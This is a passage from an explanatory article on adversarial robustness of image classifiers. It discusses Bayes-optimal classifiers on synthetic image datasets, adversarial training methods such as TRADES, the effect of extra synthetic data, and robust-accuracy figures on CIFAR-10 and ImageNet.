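A newer result also makes the robust ceiling hard to believe. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, four times the ceiling's radius of 2/255. Attacks can miss adversarial examples, so this does not strictly disprove the ceiling. But for the ceiling to hold, about a tenth of the images the model still classified correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255 would need an undiscovered adversarial example within 2/255.

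Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, weaken the robustness requirement by allowing a classifier to change its label on a small share κ of the ball around an input. They prove that the best possible accuracy under this rule rises with κ. The best classifier predicts the most common label in the ball. The weaker requirement suits random disturbances better than adversarial ones, because an adversary would look for the exceptions it permits.

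### Image distributions with a known Bayes optimal classifier

We can test the argument directly if we know g. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, built realistic image datasets for this purpose. They fitted a separate model to the images of each class in 12 face tasks, such as smiling or not smiling, and three digit tasks, such as 2 or 7. Each model is a mixture of Gaussian distributions that spread out along flat surfaces of low dimension, with a little noise in all other directions. They then drew new images from the models, which look real but slightly blurred. Because they knew the density of each class, they could compute g, and its accuracy was close to 100% on every task.

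The robustness of g depends on the noise around the surfaces. In the symmetric datasets, this noise has a small standard deviation, 0.01, for both classes. If the surfaces also have matching spreads, then as the noise tends to zero, g picks the class with the nearest surface. It then withstands any perturbation smaller than half the distance between the classes, whatever the dimension.

In the asymmetric datasets, each class also has a component with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. The density of a narrow component falls very quickly away from its surface, so the other class's wide component becomes more likely within a short distance. The boundary of g therefore passes close to most inputs.

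A one-dimensional example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the classes are equally likely and both have mean 0, with a standard deviation of 0.01 for +1 and 1 for −1. The Bayes optimal classifier predicts +1 only between about −0.03 and 0.03. Its accuracy is 0.987, but perturbations of up to r = 0.05 can make it misclassify every +1 input, so its astuteness is 0.47. Widening the interval to ±0.075 raises astuteness to 0.94 and lowers accuracy only to 0.97.

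Richardson and Weiss measured the average Euclidean size of the perturbations that changed a prediction. On face images, perturbations below 1.5 were almost invisible, while those of about 3 visibly changed the face. When g classified faces as male or female, the perturbations that changed its prediction averaged 0.9 in the asymmetric dataset and 3.3 in the symmetric one.

They then trained other classifiers on the symmetric datasets, where g is robust. On all 15, a convolutional network, a standard type of image classifier, was accurate but vulnerable to small perturbations. Support vector machines with Gaussian kernels, which are trained to keep the boundary far from the training points, were much more robust.

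| Classifier | Average perturbation needed |
|---|---|
| Bayes optimal | 3.14 |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian kernel | 2.23 |
| Convolutional network | 0.86 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.58 |

The fragility of these networks cannot come from g, because g is robust here. Memorised label noise is also an unlikely explanation, since the labels are almost certain. The networks are almost as accurate as g, but their boundaries are much closer to the data. The linear machine is also trained to have a wide margin, but it fails because no flat boundary fits these classes well.

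On real photographs, from pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the Gaussian-kernel machine was again more robust than the network, but its accuracy was on average 7% lower. Real data may contain asymmetries, so part of the difference in robustness could reflect a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The perturbation sizes also come from attacks, so they could overstate the robustness of any of the trained classifiers.

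### More data or a different training method?

Another explanation is that robustness requires more training data than accuracy does. Yang and colleagues cite a linear example of this by Schmidt and colleagues (2018). The Gaussian example with 10,000 coordinates and means of ±0.1 also shows the effect when a linear classifier uses the average of yx over the training examples as its weights. With ten training examples, the classifier's accuracy is about 0.999, but its astuteness at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05 is about 0.16. With a hundred, its astuteness is about 0.998. Small errors in the 10,000 weights mostly cancel out on ordinary inputs, but an adversary can exploit all of them.

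On the symmetric image datasets, however, Richardson and Weiss trained convolutional networks on up to a million images and found no significant improvement in robustness. Wider and deeper networks did not help either. The Gaussian-kernel machine became robust when trained on the same amount of data as the vulnerable networks, so a lack of data cannot be the whole explanation.

Data matter much more in adversarial training. Yang and colleagues compared several training methods on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 0.031. With standard adversarial training, accuracy under attack was 93% on the training images but only 44% on the test images, so much of the network's robustness did not carry over to new images.

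Dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced the gap between training and test accuracy under attack for TRADES, the method that Hagai and Weiss compared with nearest neighbours. On SVHN, the gap shrank from 24 to 6 percentage points, and test accuracy under attack rose from 58% to 63%. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy under attack rose from 49% to 52%. TRADES also made the networks much smoother. At its strongest setting, their outputs on CIFAR-10 changed about 33 times more slowly as the input moved than with ordinary training.

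Wu and colleagues show how much additional data can contribute. They used TRADES to train a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, on CIFAR-10 and 50 million artificial images from a diffusion model. They varied the share of artificial images in the training data and tested the networks with an attack weaker than AutoAttack.

| Share of artificial images | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
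|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

The artificial images raised accuracy under attack by 17 percentage points. This is consistent with the experiments of Richardson and Weiss, who varied the amount of data only in ordinary training. In ordinary training, even a million more images do little to move a network's boundary if the network already labels them correctly. In adversarial training, a boundary too close to an image produces an error that the network can learn from, and more images reveal more of these errors.

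### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Wu and colleagues got their best result by training a larger transformer for 10,000 passes. The table shows their accuracies under AutoAttack and the average Bunzel reports for 30 robust ImageNet models.

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ₂, 0.5 | 97.00% | 86.06% |
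| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| ImageNet, average of 30 models | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench was trained with 300 million artificial images and had 73.71% accuracy under attack at 8/255. An influential adversarially trained network from 2018 has 44.04% on the same leaderboard. These figures are only upper bounds on astuteness, because a stronger attack may lower them. The second-place entry had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack but 73.10% under a stronger attack.

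Larger datasets and models have also improved robustness. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, cites the 50 million extra images used for earlier CIFAR-10 records and the larger models used on ImageNet. But even the best CIFAR-10 result leaves a quarter of the test images misclassified or vulnerable to perturbations of up to 8/255, although the measured distances between classes are large enough for a classifier to label them all correctly and robustly.

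Robust networks also remain less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 184 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Only two were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.
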